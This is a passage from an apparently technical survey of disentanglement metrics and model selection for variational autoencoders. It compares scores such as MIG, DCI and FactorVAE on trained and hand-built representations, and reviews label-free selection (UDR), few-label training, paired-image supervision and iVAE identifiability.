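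The flow's best setting also depends on the data. On dSprites, λ = 0.1 does better than λ = 1, whose results vary a lot between seeds. The flow's most consistent advantage may be that its scores vary less between runs. On Shapes3D, its FactorVAE score is 0.80 ± 0.01, compared with 0.83 ± 0.15 for β-VAE. The averages are close, but a single run of β-VAE could score much higher or lower than its average.

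Some reported improvements are no larger than the half standard deviation in the illustration. *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 paper, adds a sparsity penalty to FactorVAE. On Cars3D, this raises the FactorVAE score from 0.708 to 0.752 and the DCI score from 0.135 to 0.144. Chi and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.052 and 0.019 for these scores with plain FactorVAE on the same data set. If the runs in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* vary by similar amounts, the gains are about 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations, and confirming the smaller one would take about 70 runs of each version. Chi and colleagues also report a FactorVAE score of 0.906 for plain FactorVAE, and the gap between this and the 0.708 in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* is more than four times the gain from the penalty.

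## Smaller and hand-built tests in which the scores disagree

The 2018 study found that most scores correlate, yet recent papers often get a different ranking of methods from each score. Carbonneau and colleagues also found much less agreement in an experiment on fewer models. They imitated an engineer who has already chosen β-VAE and wants the best settings for it. On each of two datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB, they trained one model for each of the 36 combinations of six β values and six numbers of codes, then ranked the models by each score.

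The Kendall correlations between the rankings were often weak, and some were negative. Engineers using different scores would have picked different models, even if the scores were meant to measure the same property. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because the correlations, especially the strong ones, mostly had the same sign on both data sets.

### Why the agreement was weaker than in 2018

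The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | 2018 study | Carbonneau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models per data set | 1,800 | 36 |
| Methods | six | β-VAE only |
| Values of β | 1 to 16 | 0.001 to 100 |
| Codes | 10 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| Seeds per setting | 50 | 1 |
| Correlation | Spearman | Kendall |

Some of the gap is only apparent, because Cars3D and SmallNORB are two of the four data sets on which the 2018 correlations were already mild. Kendall's figure also tends to be lower than Spearman's for the same data. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. Switching from Spearman to Kendall can't turn a positive correlation negative, but having a small number of models can. For two unrelated rankings of 36 models, Kendall's figure has a standard deviation of 0.12, so values between about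 −0.23 and 0.23 are compatible with no relation.

Using one seed per setting doesn't by itself make two scores disagree, because both are always computed on the same trained network. It does make the choice of setting unreliable, since a different setting might score best with another seed.

The number of codes is probably the most important difference. Cars3D has three factors, so a network with two codes has to mix factors to store them all, while a network with 64 codes has plenty of room to store copies of them. The 2018 models rarely produced copies, which helped modularity and compactness scores agree. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest that the number of codes could explain why scores for different properties correlate. If there are exactly as many codes as factors and every factor is represented, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness.

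Changing the number of codes can also change one score without affecting another. If a network splits a factor evenly over two codes, the completeness for that factor is 1 − log_d 2, where d is the total number of codes. Completeness is therefore 0 with two codes, 0.5 with four and 0.83 with 64. The MIG for that factor is 0 regardless of d.

The wide range of β adds models that are close to plain autoencoders and others in which nearly all the codes may be inactive. Failed models raise the correlation between two metrics only if they score low on both, and the Modularity score can be fairly high for inactive codes. Carbonneau and colleagues did not vary these conditions one at a time, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

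### Built representations with a known answer

When two scores disagree about a trained network, it is hard to say which is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how the network's codes relate to the factors. In the rest of their tests, Carbonneau and colleagues therefore drew factor values at random, usually for eight factors, and calculated the codes from them with their own formulas instead of a network.

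The noise test started with one code per factor and gradually replaced the codes with random numbers. Most scores fell from 1 to nearly 0, as they should for pure noise. The Modularity score remained too high, as did DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores when computed with a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero. These DCI scores stayed over 0.3 because the lasso finds a few accidental relations in the noise and discards the rest, which makes the codes appear to match the factors neatly. At moderate noise levels, MIG and related scores fell quickly because noise moves codes into neighbouring bins.

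The next test mixes the factors by making each code (1 − α) times its own factor plus α times a neighbouring one. At α = 0.5, every code is the average of two factors, yet the BetaVAE score is still perfect. Fixing a factor reduces the variation in two codes, and this pair is different for each factor, so the classifier can always identify which factor was fixed. With eight factors, these codes also lose information, since raising the odd-numbered factors and lowering the even-numbered ones by the same amount leaves every code unchanged.

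The FactorVAE score is also lenient. At α = 0.4, fixing a factor removes 69% of the variance of its own code and 31% of the variance of the neighbouring code. The right code then almost always has the lowest ratio, so the score is about 1 even though nearly a third of each code's variance comes from the wrong factor.

MIG has the opposite problem. It is 0 at α = 0.5, and it would also be 0 if every code mixed all eight factors equally. DCI-D distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67 to a code that depends equally on two of the eight factors and 0 to one that depends equally on all eight.

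**Copies.** They then stored each factor in more than one code, either as identical copies or, for angles, as a sine and a cosine. The DCI scores below come from a lasso or from a random forest, which averages many decision trees trained on random parts of the data:

| Score | Sine and cosine | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Modularity score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
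| DCI-D, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI completeness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DCI completeness, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All these representations are modular and none is compact, so the DCI-D score of 1.0 and the MIG score of 0.0 are both correct. But MIG doesn't distinguish two copies from four, because it uses only the best two codes. Completeness computed with a random forest does distinguish them, whereas completeness computed with a lasso doesn't detect the copies at all, because the lasso uses one copy and sets the weights of the others to zero.

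SAP's 0.6 for sine and cosine comes from the shape of the curves and is not a sign of moderate compactness. For a continuous factor, SAP uses the share of the factor's variance that each code explains in a linear fit. For an angle between 0 and 2π, the sine explains 6/π², or about 0.61, and the cosine explains none. The gap between them is therefore 0.61, even though both codes are needed to recover the angle.

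**Curved relations.** A code may also follow its factor along a curve. If the curve always rises, the code still holds all the information about the factor, so the scores should not change, but many of them fell. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give an example with two factors, each uniform between −1 and 1, and two codes equal to their fifteenth powers. SAP is only 0.32, because a straight line fits such a curve badly. Scores that use bins are also affected, because cutting the range of such a code into 20 equal bins puts 86% of the data in the middle two, and most differences in the factor disappear.

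**Unmeasured factors.** Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect representation of eight factors and computed the scores using only some of those factors. Most scores stayed at their maximum, but the Modularity score and IRS did not. This matters outside synthetic data, where nobody can list every factor. In *GDLAM*, for example, the seven factors all describe the movement of a robot's arm and gripper, so a code that recorded the lighting could distort the Modularity score.

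### The recommended score and its costs

Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that DCI with a random forest is the best all-round choice. It reports the three properties separately, handles nonlinear relations, doesn't require binning and gives dead codes little weight. They advise great caution with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores because, in their summary, neither reliably measures any of the three properties.

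However, the recommended score was by far the slowest of those tested, and it needs a fair amount of labelled data. Users also have to tune its forest by cross-validation, testing each setting on data held out from training. A badly tuned forest overfits, which makes explicitness come out too high and the other two properties too low. Two groups that tune their forests differently can therefore get different scores for the same network.

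Sampling error also affects the scores. Even with 10,000 examples, DCI from a random forest was typically off by about 0.03 in their tests, which is more than Chi and colleagues' lead of 0.008 in DCI-D on Shapes3D. Carbonneau and colleagues advise calculating a score several times on the same representation and reporting the spread. They also advise giving results for each factor, since an average can hide one that the network handles badly.

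Researchers have followed this advice only in part. *L-VAE*, for example, uses Carbonneau and colleagues' code but still measures modularity with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores.

### A mixture that gets a perfect FactorVAE score

Sepliarskaia and colleagues looked for single representations that expose a fault in a score. One has three independent factors, a, b and c, each with a standard normal distribution, and three codes:

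- code 1 = 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.5c
- code 2 = 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.5c
- code 3 = 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.6c

Every code depends heavily on every factor. Code 1 contains as much of c as of a. Yet the FactorVAE score is 1.

The score depends on which code's variance falls most when a factor is fixed. The variance of code 1 is 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.66. Fixing a removes 0.25 and leaves 0.41, so the ratio is 0.41/0.66 = 0.62. The others follow in the same way:

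| Fixed factor | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| b | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| c | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Code 1 has the lowest ratio for factor a, code 2 for b and code 3 for c, so each factor appears to have its own code. The differences are small, but the order hardly ever changes in batches of 128, because the codes share the factors that still vary and so their variances rise and fall together.

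This is a fault of the score, because changing c alone moves all three codes by similar amounts, so the codes are not modular under any usual definition. DCI-D's formula, applied to the exact mutual information between these codes and factors, gives only about 0.06.

### A nearly clean matrix that gets 0.6

Their counterexample for DCI-D is harder to judge. There are 11 factors and 11 codes. Each code has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. The score of a code is

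1 + 0.8 log₁₁ 0.8 + 10 × 0.02 log₁₁ 0.02 = 1 − 0.074 − 0.326 = 0.60

All the codes are alike, so DCI-D is 0.60 as well. Sepliarskaia and colleagues call this too low, because each code captures one factor well and the rest equally poorly.

Most of the loss comes from the ten small shares. If all of the same 20% went to one wrong factor, the score would rise to 0.79. DCI-D uses entropy, which is higher when the 20% is spread across several factors.

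Another formula reverses this preference. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, propose a score based on "exclusivity", which is a code's largest entry minus the root mean square of its other entries. If we apply three formulas to the same entries, we get:

| Where the other 20% goes | DCI-D | Exclusivity | Modularity score |
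|---|---|---|---|
| ten factors, 2% each | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.999 |
| one factor | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.994 |

All three formulas agree on a perfect code, so the dispute is mainly about what modularity should mean when it is imperfect. Someone who wants to edit an image by changing one code may prefer ten faint side effects to one obvious one, which favours exclusivity. Someone who wants to know how many factors a code is involved with may prefer DCI-D.

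The example still shows that a mediocre-looking DCI-D of 0.6 can describe codes that are 80% devoted to one factor. With many factors, small estimation errors can add up to a similar drop in the score.

In a third example, the network barely stores the second factor. One code has an importance of 1 for the first factor, and the other has only 0.09 for the second factor and 0.01 for the first. DCI-D is 0.957, because the weak code has just 1/11 of the weight. Sepliarskaia and colleagues count this as a failure too. But the representation lacks explicitness, which DCI reports separately, so the example is a reason not to quote DCI-D alone.

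### Rotated and constant codes

Definitions also determine whether a rotated representation, such as one that stores the sum and difference of two positions, counts as disentangled. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that rotating a perfect representation keeps its factors independent, and that a good score should reflect this. Under the definition of modularity used so far, however, the rotated codes are entangled.

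Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, scored ten hand-built representations, including a rotated one. The rotated representation scored 0.96 on the BetaVAE score, 0.34 on the FactorVAE score, 0.17 on MIG and 0.40 on DCI-D. The high BetaVAE score is consistent with Kim and Mnih's criticism that the metric's linear classifier can use combinations of codes. Whether 0.96 is a mistake depends on whether one accepts rotated codes as disentangled.

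Zhang and Sugiyama also tested an encoder that outputs the same codes for every input. They count it as perfectly modular, since no code depends on more than one factor. Their own modularity metrics give it a score of 1, while MIG and DCI-D give it 0. Zhang and Sugiyama prefer to measure usefulness separately from modularity.

One of their results shows how much an implementation can matter. In a case they call misalignment, MIG and DCI-D are both 1.00, but the FactorVAE score is 0.00. The usual FactorVAE score uses a majority vote, which should do at least as well as guessing. Their version probably requires code 1 to match factor 1, code 2 to match factor 2 and so on, while the usual version accepts any order.

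### How often the faults matter

A real fault in a score may rarely affect how it ranks trained models. Sepliarskaia and colleagues added their own new score to the 2018 correlation tables for dSprites and Cars3D, and found that all the scores were strongly correlated on both datasets. Locatello and colleagues had called the Cars3D correlations mild, although the numbers in the two papers are largely the same.

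Sepliarskaia and colleagues designed a new score, 3CharM, to reflect modularity, compactness and explicitness together. For each code, it takes the gap between the best and second-best factors, and it then keeps the best code for each factor. Carbonneau and colleagues tested it under the name DCIMIG and found that it gives 1.0 to a representation with four copies of each factor, so a high score does not show that a representation is compact. Sepliarskaia and colleagues' definition allows such copies because one may choose a subset of the codes and ignore the rest.

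### Two failings in how scores match codes to factors

Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, describe two further ways an entangled representation can get a high score. One is that most scores match each factor to its best code separately, so the same code can represent two factors. This is why MIG gives the Merged apple network the maximum score.

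Their example works with the apples too. Suppose code 1 is 0 for small green apples, 1 for large red ones and random for the other two kinds, while code 2 is pure noise. Code 1 then predicts both size and colour with 75% accuracy. Now suppose code 2 learns to predict colour with 70% accuracy and still holds nothing about size. Mahon and colleagues consider this an improvement, because the network now has a separate colour code and only needs to remove colour from code 1. The scores change as follows:

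| Score | Code 2 is noise | Code 2 predicts colour |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SAP | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| DCI-D's formula on mutual information | 0 | 0.24 |

MIG and SAP fall because colour is now in two codes, which a score for compactness should penalise. However, they don't reward the new colour code for being separate from size. Mahon and colleagues report that DCI also falls, but they average its disentanglement and completeness parts. The disentanglement part alone (DCI-D) rises, so the criticism applies more to scores for compactness than to scores for modularity.

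Their remedy is to match all the factors to codes at once, using each code at most once. In Merged, one factor would then have to take a dead code, which would expose the fault. They found that the usual procedure assigned two factors to the same code in some trained models, including β-VAE and FactorVAE.

The other failing is that the scores check codes one at a time and miss information that only a combination of codes reveals. For a severe case, suppose a network for the apples has a size code, a colour code and a "match" code, which is 1 for small green and large red apples and 0 for the others. The match code changes whenever size or colour changes alone, so it is not modular. But on its own it reveals nothing about either factor, so MIG, DCI-D, the BetaVAE score and the FactorVAE score are all 1, SAP is at its maximum of 0.5, and the Modularity score is calculated as if the match code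 were dead. Yet colour and match together determine size exactly, so deleting the size code would not remove size from the representation. Likewise, a high score would not guarantee that the bank could remove gender before a loan decision by deleting the gender code.

To look for such cases in trained models, Mahon and colleagues removed the code assigned to a factor and trained a small neural network to predict the factor from the rest. On Shapes3D, a network that used all of β-VAE's codes was right 99.8% of the time, and removing the assigned code lowered the accuracy by only 8 points on average, so the information was not confined to one code. It could have been hidden in combinations of codes or simply copied in another code, since either would have this effect. Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues (2023), in *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice*, also report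 that one can recover a factor from an altered representation, and conclude that scores such as DCI and MIG can be too optimistic even on synthetic data.

### Scores against visual judgement

Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, compared scores with what they could see in the pictures. They trained six methods with 20 codes on MPI3D-toy. One was InfoVAE, another variant of the variational autoencoder. The results were:

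| Method | DCI | FactorVAE score | SAP | MIG | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.392 | 0.458 | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.646 |
| FactorVAE | 0.389 | 0.449 | 0.136 | 0.203 | 0.577 |
| β-VAE | 0.373 | 0.501 | 0.135 | 0.212 | 0.517 |
| InfoVAE | 0.381 | 0.523 | 0.128 | 0.210 | 0.514 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.385 | 0.587 | 0.127 | 0.188 | 0.358 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.359 | 0.584 | 0.111 | 0.163 | 0.340 |

The FactorVAE score ranks the methods in nearly the reverse order of some other scores. Its Spearman correlation is −0.89 with both SAP and IRS, −0.54 with DCI and −0.46 with MIG. But the comparison covers only six models, and their DCI scores are all within 0.033 of each other. Differences that small could easily change with the seed.

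Abdi and colleagues ranked the methods overall by dividing each score by the highest value in its column and adding each method's five results. β-TCVAE came first and DIP-VAE-II last. This ranking depends heavily on IRS, the score that varies most between the methods. Without IRS, β-TCVAE falls to fifth and DIP-VAE-I comes first, just ahead of β-VAE.

They then varied one code at a time and looked at the decoded pictures. None of the models was truly disentangled. DIP-VAE-II looked more promising than methods that had scored higher, and it left the fewest codes unused. Because of this mismatch, they judged all five scores inadequate.

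Part of the mismatch may come from compactness, because a network with 20 codes for seven factors may store some factors in more than one code. This duplication lowers MIG and SAP but might not bother a person looking at one code at a time. DIP-VAE-II did rank second on the FactorVAE score, which ignores duplicates.

The visual evidence is limited, though. The published pictures show each model's codes on a single random image, and Abdi and colleagues say that they had not tried enough settings and that their eight-hour training limit was too short. Their study shows that scores and visual impressions can conflict, but six undertrained models are too little evidence to decide which to trust.

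## Choosing and training models with no labels, few labels or paired images

Every disentanglement score, including MIG and DCI-D, requires known factor values, so someone with only unlabelled images can train VAEs but can't score them. Yet scores vary so much between seeds that picking the right run matters as much as picking the right method. Locatello and colleagues therefore also used the models from the 2018 study to test whether good models can be chosen without labels.

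They first looked for a rule of thumb for choosing the regularisation strength. For each method, they plotted the median score of the 50 seeds against the strength, and found no consistent rule. Next they tried quantities that need no labels, namely the reconstruction error, the KL term, the complete VAE loss and the total correlation of the codes. Some of these correlated with some of the scores, but there was no clear pattern, as one would expect from Theorem 1.

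### Reusing a setting that worked elsewhere

Their last idea was to find a good setting where labels exist, for example on dSprites, and use it on new data. They tested it like this:

1. Pick a seed, a score and a data set at random, and find the combination of method and strength that scores highest.
2. Take a model with the same combination but another seed.
3. Compare it with a randomly chosen model, either on the same score and data set or on different ones.

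Over 10,000 repetitions, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model in the following share of cases:

| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would succeed about 50% of the time, or slightly more because ties count as successes. Even the best case is well below 100%, mainly because scores also depend on the seed. If method and strength explain 59% of the variance and the scores are normally distributed, the best of 36 combinations under one seed should beat a random model under another seed about 83% of the time.

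Most scores agree only with some qualification, since choosing a model by one score and judging it by another has a success rate of 62.6%, compared with 80.7% when the same score is used for both. The advantage over a coin toss falls from 30.7 percentage points to 12.6, a loss of about three-fifths. Some of this loss is due to the Modularity score, which agrees poorly with the others and appears in a third of the possible pairs. If those pairs did no better than chance, the rest would average about 69%, which is still far below 80.7%.

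Good settings are even less reliable when the data set changes. They carried over reliably only between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which contain the same shapes. Even when a setting carries over, the engineer still has to tell good random seeds from bad ones.

### Preferring runs that resemble one another

Training many models and picking one with a label-free rule is itself an unsupervised method, so Theorem 1 also covers the rule. Such a rule can only work if it adds an assumption. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) assume that disentangled runs are all alike, while entangled runs differ from one another.

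The first half of the argument is based on the work of Rolínek and colleagues. If the noise in a VAE favours particular directions in the data, successful runs should all find those directions and differ only in the order and sign of their codes. The second half is based mostly on experiments in which networks trained on the same task developed different internal representations.

Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), compares each model with others that have the same setting but different seeds. For every pair of models, it does the following:

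1. It measures how similar each code of one model is to each code of the other, ignoring the sign. The measure is either a rank correlation or a weight from a lasso regression.
2. It gives each active code the value (max R)² / ΣR, where the R's are the code's similarities to all the codes of the other model. The result is high only if the code has one strong match and no others.
3. It averages these values over the active codes of both models. A code counts as active if its KL term exceeds 0.01.

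A model's UDR is the median over its comparisons. For the apples with two independent factors, the rank-correlation version gives:

| Codes of the first run | Codes of the second run | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| size, colour | colour, size with the sign reversed | 1 |
| size, colour | size + colour, size − colour | 0.35 |
| size + colour, size − colour | size + colour, size − colour | 1 |
| size only | size only | 1 |

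In the second row, every similarity is 0.71, so each code gets 0.5/1.41 = 0.35. The last two rows show the score's weaknesses, since runs that are all entangled in the same way get the maximum score, and so do runs that all ignore the same factor. Duan and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and say that models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than those that learn all of them.

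The UDR paper also describes a "herd effect". A model's score depends on the models it is compared with, so UDR can't detect a single disentangled model among entangled ones. A variant that compares models across all hyperparameter settings reduces this problem when the goal is to choose an individual model.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models with 50 seeds per setting, using the published 2018 models for dSprites and Shapes3D. On these two data sets, UDR had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four labelled scores (the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG and DCI-D), and the variant had 0.60. The labelled scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR agrees with them almost as well as they agree among themselves, although failed models could raise all three figures. For individual methods, the correlation with MIG ranged from 0.37 to 0.81.

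The method doesn't need 50 seeds per setting, which is more than most people train. For β-VAE on dSprites, its correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.61 using 45 comparisons per model and 0.51 using five.

Duan and colleagues see an advantage in UDR over labelled scores because it doesn't require a model to learn one particular set of factors. For example, a colour can be described by its hue and saturation or by its amounts of red, green and blue. A model does well on a labelled score only if it learns the description in that score's list of factors, but it can do well on UDR with either description if different runs consistently learn the same one. In one of their examples, a β-TCVAE model and a β-VAE model had nearly the same FactorVAE score (0.774 and 0.751) but different UDRs (0.444 and 0.607), and the β-VAE model's decoded pictures looked clearly more disentangled.

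### When stable runs are all wrong

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, name two properties that UDR might not distinguish. A model is statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained run produces the same representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the factors that generated the data. UDR measures the agreement between runs that statistical identifiability describes, but people want a representation that matches the factors.

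They prove that the first kind needs hardly any assumptions about the data. Suppose that training always leads to the same outputs, and that the part of the network after the representation stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The representations from two runs then differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift, plus an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the distortion grows. Linear ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation, so the runs nearly agree code by code.

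This argument does not involve the true factors. To show that the codes match them, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the real generator preserves distances in a similar way and that the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. These assumptions restrict which generators could have produced the images, so Theorem 1 does not apply, for the same reason that it does not apply to the result of Horan and colleagues. On several synthetic data sets, a plain autoencoder followed by linear ICA was competitive with some of the best existing models.

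Agreement between models could mislead on the altered pictures of Zietlow and colleagues, which favour entangled codes. If VAEs trained on such pictures all learned the same entangled codes, UDR would rank them highly. Duan and colleagues exclude this case by limiting their argument to "non-adversarial" data, but someone with unlabelled photographs can't check whether they are non-adversarial.

Researchers still use agreement between runs. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) chooses its settings by the median correlation between pairs of runs. It warns that reconstruction error may jump at a slightly different setting while agreement remains acceptable, so both need to be checked.

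### A hundred labelled pictures

Labelling a few pictures by hand often takes little effort. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D to test how much 100 or 1,000 labelled pictures help in choosing and training models. 100 pictures are about 0.01% of dSprites.

The first half of the study used labels only to choose among trained models. For each method, it trained groups of 36 models without labels, using six regularization strengths and six random seeds. It scored each model on the labelled pictures, kept the best, and then scored the models again on 10,000 new examples. With only 100 labels, rankings by MIG and DCI-D generally correlated well with the final scores, except for the Modularity score. SAP did worse because it has to train a classifier for every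 factor, and one factor in Cars3D has 183 values. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores could not be used for this selection because they require pictures generated with chosen factor values.

This is consistent with the finding that scores calculated on 100 examples are unstable, because finding a good model among 36 very unequal ones takes less precision than ranking two similar methods.

In the second half, they used 90% of the labels in training and the rest for choosing. They added a term to the VAE loss that compares the codes with the labels:

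−Σᵢ [vᵢ log σ(rᵢ) + (1 − vᵢ) log(1 − σ(rᵢ))]

Here vᵢ is the value of factor i rescaled to between 0 and 1, rᵢ is the mean of code i, and σ is a function that maps any number into the same range. The term assigns factor i to code i.

To compare the two uses of the labels, they drew a score and a data set at random and noted which approach had produced the best model. They also tried careless labels. With 100 labelled pictures, training with the labels won this often:

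| Labels | Share of trials won |
|---|---|
| exact | 70.5% |
| each factor reduced to at most five values | 64.8% |
| each value random with a probability of 10% | 67.5% |
| only two of the factors labelled | 50.0% |

Each approach used four methods, so 50% means no difference. Both approaches were robust to careless labels, and Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors roughly rather than fewer factors exactly. An encoder trained only on the labelled pictures did worse than the models that also learned from unlabelled ones.

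Theorem 1 does not apply here because the labels give some of the factor values. In the moving-square example, one exact label, such as (0.84, 0.50) rather than (0.79, 0.27), shows which of the two descriptions the labeller used. With only a few labels, we have to assume that the labelled examples are representative of the rest. Using the labels only to choose a model also requires at least one of the trained models to be good, so this approach still depends on the VAE's inductive biases.

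### Pairs of images that share some factors

Sometimes nobody can put a number on a factor, but it is easy to find two pictures that share it. One can photograph several people in the same glasses without having to define a scale for glasses. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what such pairs can guarantee. They split disentanglement into two requirements for a model that draws pictures from codes:

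- Consistency: as long as the size code stays fixed, the size of the drawn object never changes.
- Restrictiveness: if only the size code changes, nothing but the size changes.

They proved that a model which reproduces the distribution of pairs sharing a known factor is consistent for that factor. It need not be restrictive, as the apples show. Suppose the two apples in each pair are the same size, and a model's codes are size and match, where match is yes for small green and large red apples and no for the others. Fixing the size code and redrawing the match code gives two apples of the same size with independent random colours, exactly as in the data, so the model fits perfectly. But changing the size code alone also changes the colour.

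Adding pairs that share their colour solves this problem, because the second code must then keep the colour fixed. In general, consistency for every factor implies full disentanglement, and so does restrictiveness for every factor. Pairs in which only one known factor changes guarantee restrictiveness for that factor. For ordered factors, knowing which of two pictures has the higher value is also enough.

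Shu and colleagues tested this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make data that a second network can't tell from real data. With pairs for every factor, MIG was consistently high on five data sets. They also trained 864 models on Shapes3D with information about a single factor, aimed at only one of the two requirements. The two requirements were still strongly correlated. Since the pairs can't guarantee this, they attribute it to the models' inductive bias, and think it has led other researchers to believe that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it. Compactness and modularity may be correlated in VAEs for a similar reason.

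These guarantees require someone to know which factor each pair shares. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) drop that requirement in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Their motivating example is a camera filming a robot arm, where some joints move between two nearby frames, others don't, and nobody records which.

They prove that the factors are identifiable, up to reordering and a separate rescaling of each, under these conditions:

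- The factors are independent and continuous, and the generator is smooth and invertible.
- The number of factors that change is fixed and known, although which ones change is not.
- For every factor, there is some chance that two randomly drawn pairs have that factor, and no other, in common among the factors they share.
- The amount of data is unlimited.

The third condition rules out, for example, two factors that always change together. The moving square shows how pairs avoid the problem in Theorem 1, since the two programs draw the same single pictures but different pairs. If the two pictures in a pair share a vertical position, the square moves horizontally between them, which changes both of the second program's variables. If that program made its own pairs by keeping one variable fixed, the square would move along other paths.

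The practical method, Ada-GVAE, is a β-VAE that guesses which factors a pair shares:

1. It encodes both pictures and calculates, for each code, the KL divergence between the two encodings.
2. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence. For divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.1, the threshold is 2.1.
3. It treats the codes below the threshold as shared and replaces both encodings of each by their average. Here these are the first three codes.
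4. It decodes both pictures and trains on the usual loss.

Averaging gives both images the same value for each shared code, so the remaining codes must represent any differences between them.

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from five data sets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. They used reconstruction loss to choose among the paired models, without labels, and the chosen models clearly beat the unsupervised ones. The chosen models remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to pick the best unsupervised models.

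Reconstruction error was of little use for choosing models in the 2018 study. It probably works here because of the averaging. When an entangled encoder spreads one changed factor over several codes, the change in some of them may fall below the threshold, and averaging those codes destroys information that the decoder needs. An ordinary VAE doesn't average codes, so entanglement doesn't cause this loss.

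The more factors the two pictures shared, the better the method worked. Telling the model about one changed factor generally helped if it was the only change, but did harm if other factors had changed too, especially on the data sets with more factors. All the pairs came from data sets with known factor values, so the shared factors were exactly equal. Two frames of a real video might differ slightly in every factor, and Locatello and colleagues accept that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice.

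### An extra observed variable

Photographs often come with other information, such as when or where they were taken. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) prove in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that such a variable, u, can make the factors identifiable even though it isn't a label for any of them. They assume that the factors are independent once u is known, and that their distributions change with u.

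An example with two normally distributed factors recorded in two periods, where u is the period, shows why. Both factors have a variance of 1 in the first period, and their variances are 1 and 4 in the second. Rotating the factors by 45° gives two new variables that are independent in the first period, which is the ambiguity behind Theorem 1, but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second. Only the original factors are independent in both periods, so one can reject the rotated ones.

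If u changed only the means of the two factors and left their variances equal, the rotated variables would be independent in every period, so the ambiguity would remain. The theorem excludes this case. It also requires u to take nk + 1 values with sufficiently different effects, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of changing parameters for each. Two factors whose means and variances both change therefore need five values.

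Khemakhem and colleagues built a VAE on this principle, the iVAE, and tested it on artificial data with five factors and 40 periods of 1,000 samples. Its codes had an average correlation above 0.95 with the factors they were matched to. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. A correction to the paper withdraws the claim that the theorem also covers discrete observations, because the proof contained an error.

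*I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the ideal conditions that the guarantee for an iVAE requires in practice: an infinitely flexible network, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of the factors given the data, infinite data, and training that finds the best possible solution. Almost any variable can serve as u in principle, but a variable such as the time of day won't help separate two factors that it doesn't affect.

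### Comparing methods that had different information

If an iVAE beats a β-VAE, that does not show that the iVAE is the better method in general, because it was also given the auxiliary variable u. Methods trained on labels or paired images have a similar advantage, since the extra information rules out representations that an unsupervised method cannot. Comparing them with unsupervised methods therefore measures the combined effect of the method and the extra information.

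Labels can also favour a method more subtly, by giving it the same factors that the final score uses. If the labels and the score both describe colour by hue and saturation, a method that uses the labels can learn that description directly. An unsupervised method that represents colour as red, green and blue scores lower, even though its description is equally valid.

A comparison is fairer when all the methods get the same supervision. In the few-label study, for example, one group of models trained on 100 labels, and the same 100 were used to select among the models in the other group. If a new method needs paired images, researchers should compare it with at least some other methods that use pairs, and report who or what chose the pairs.

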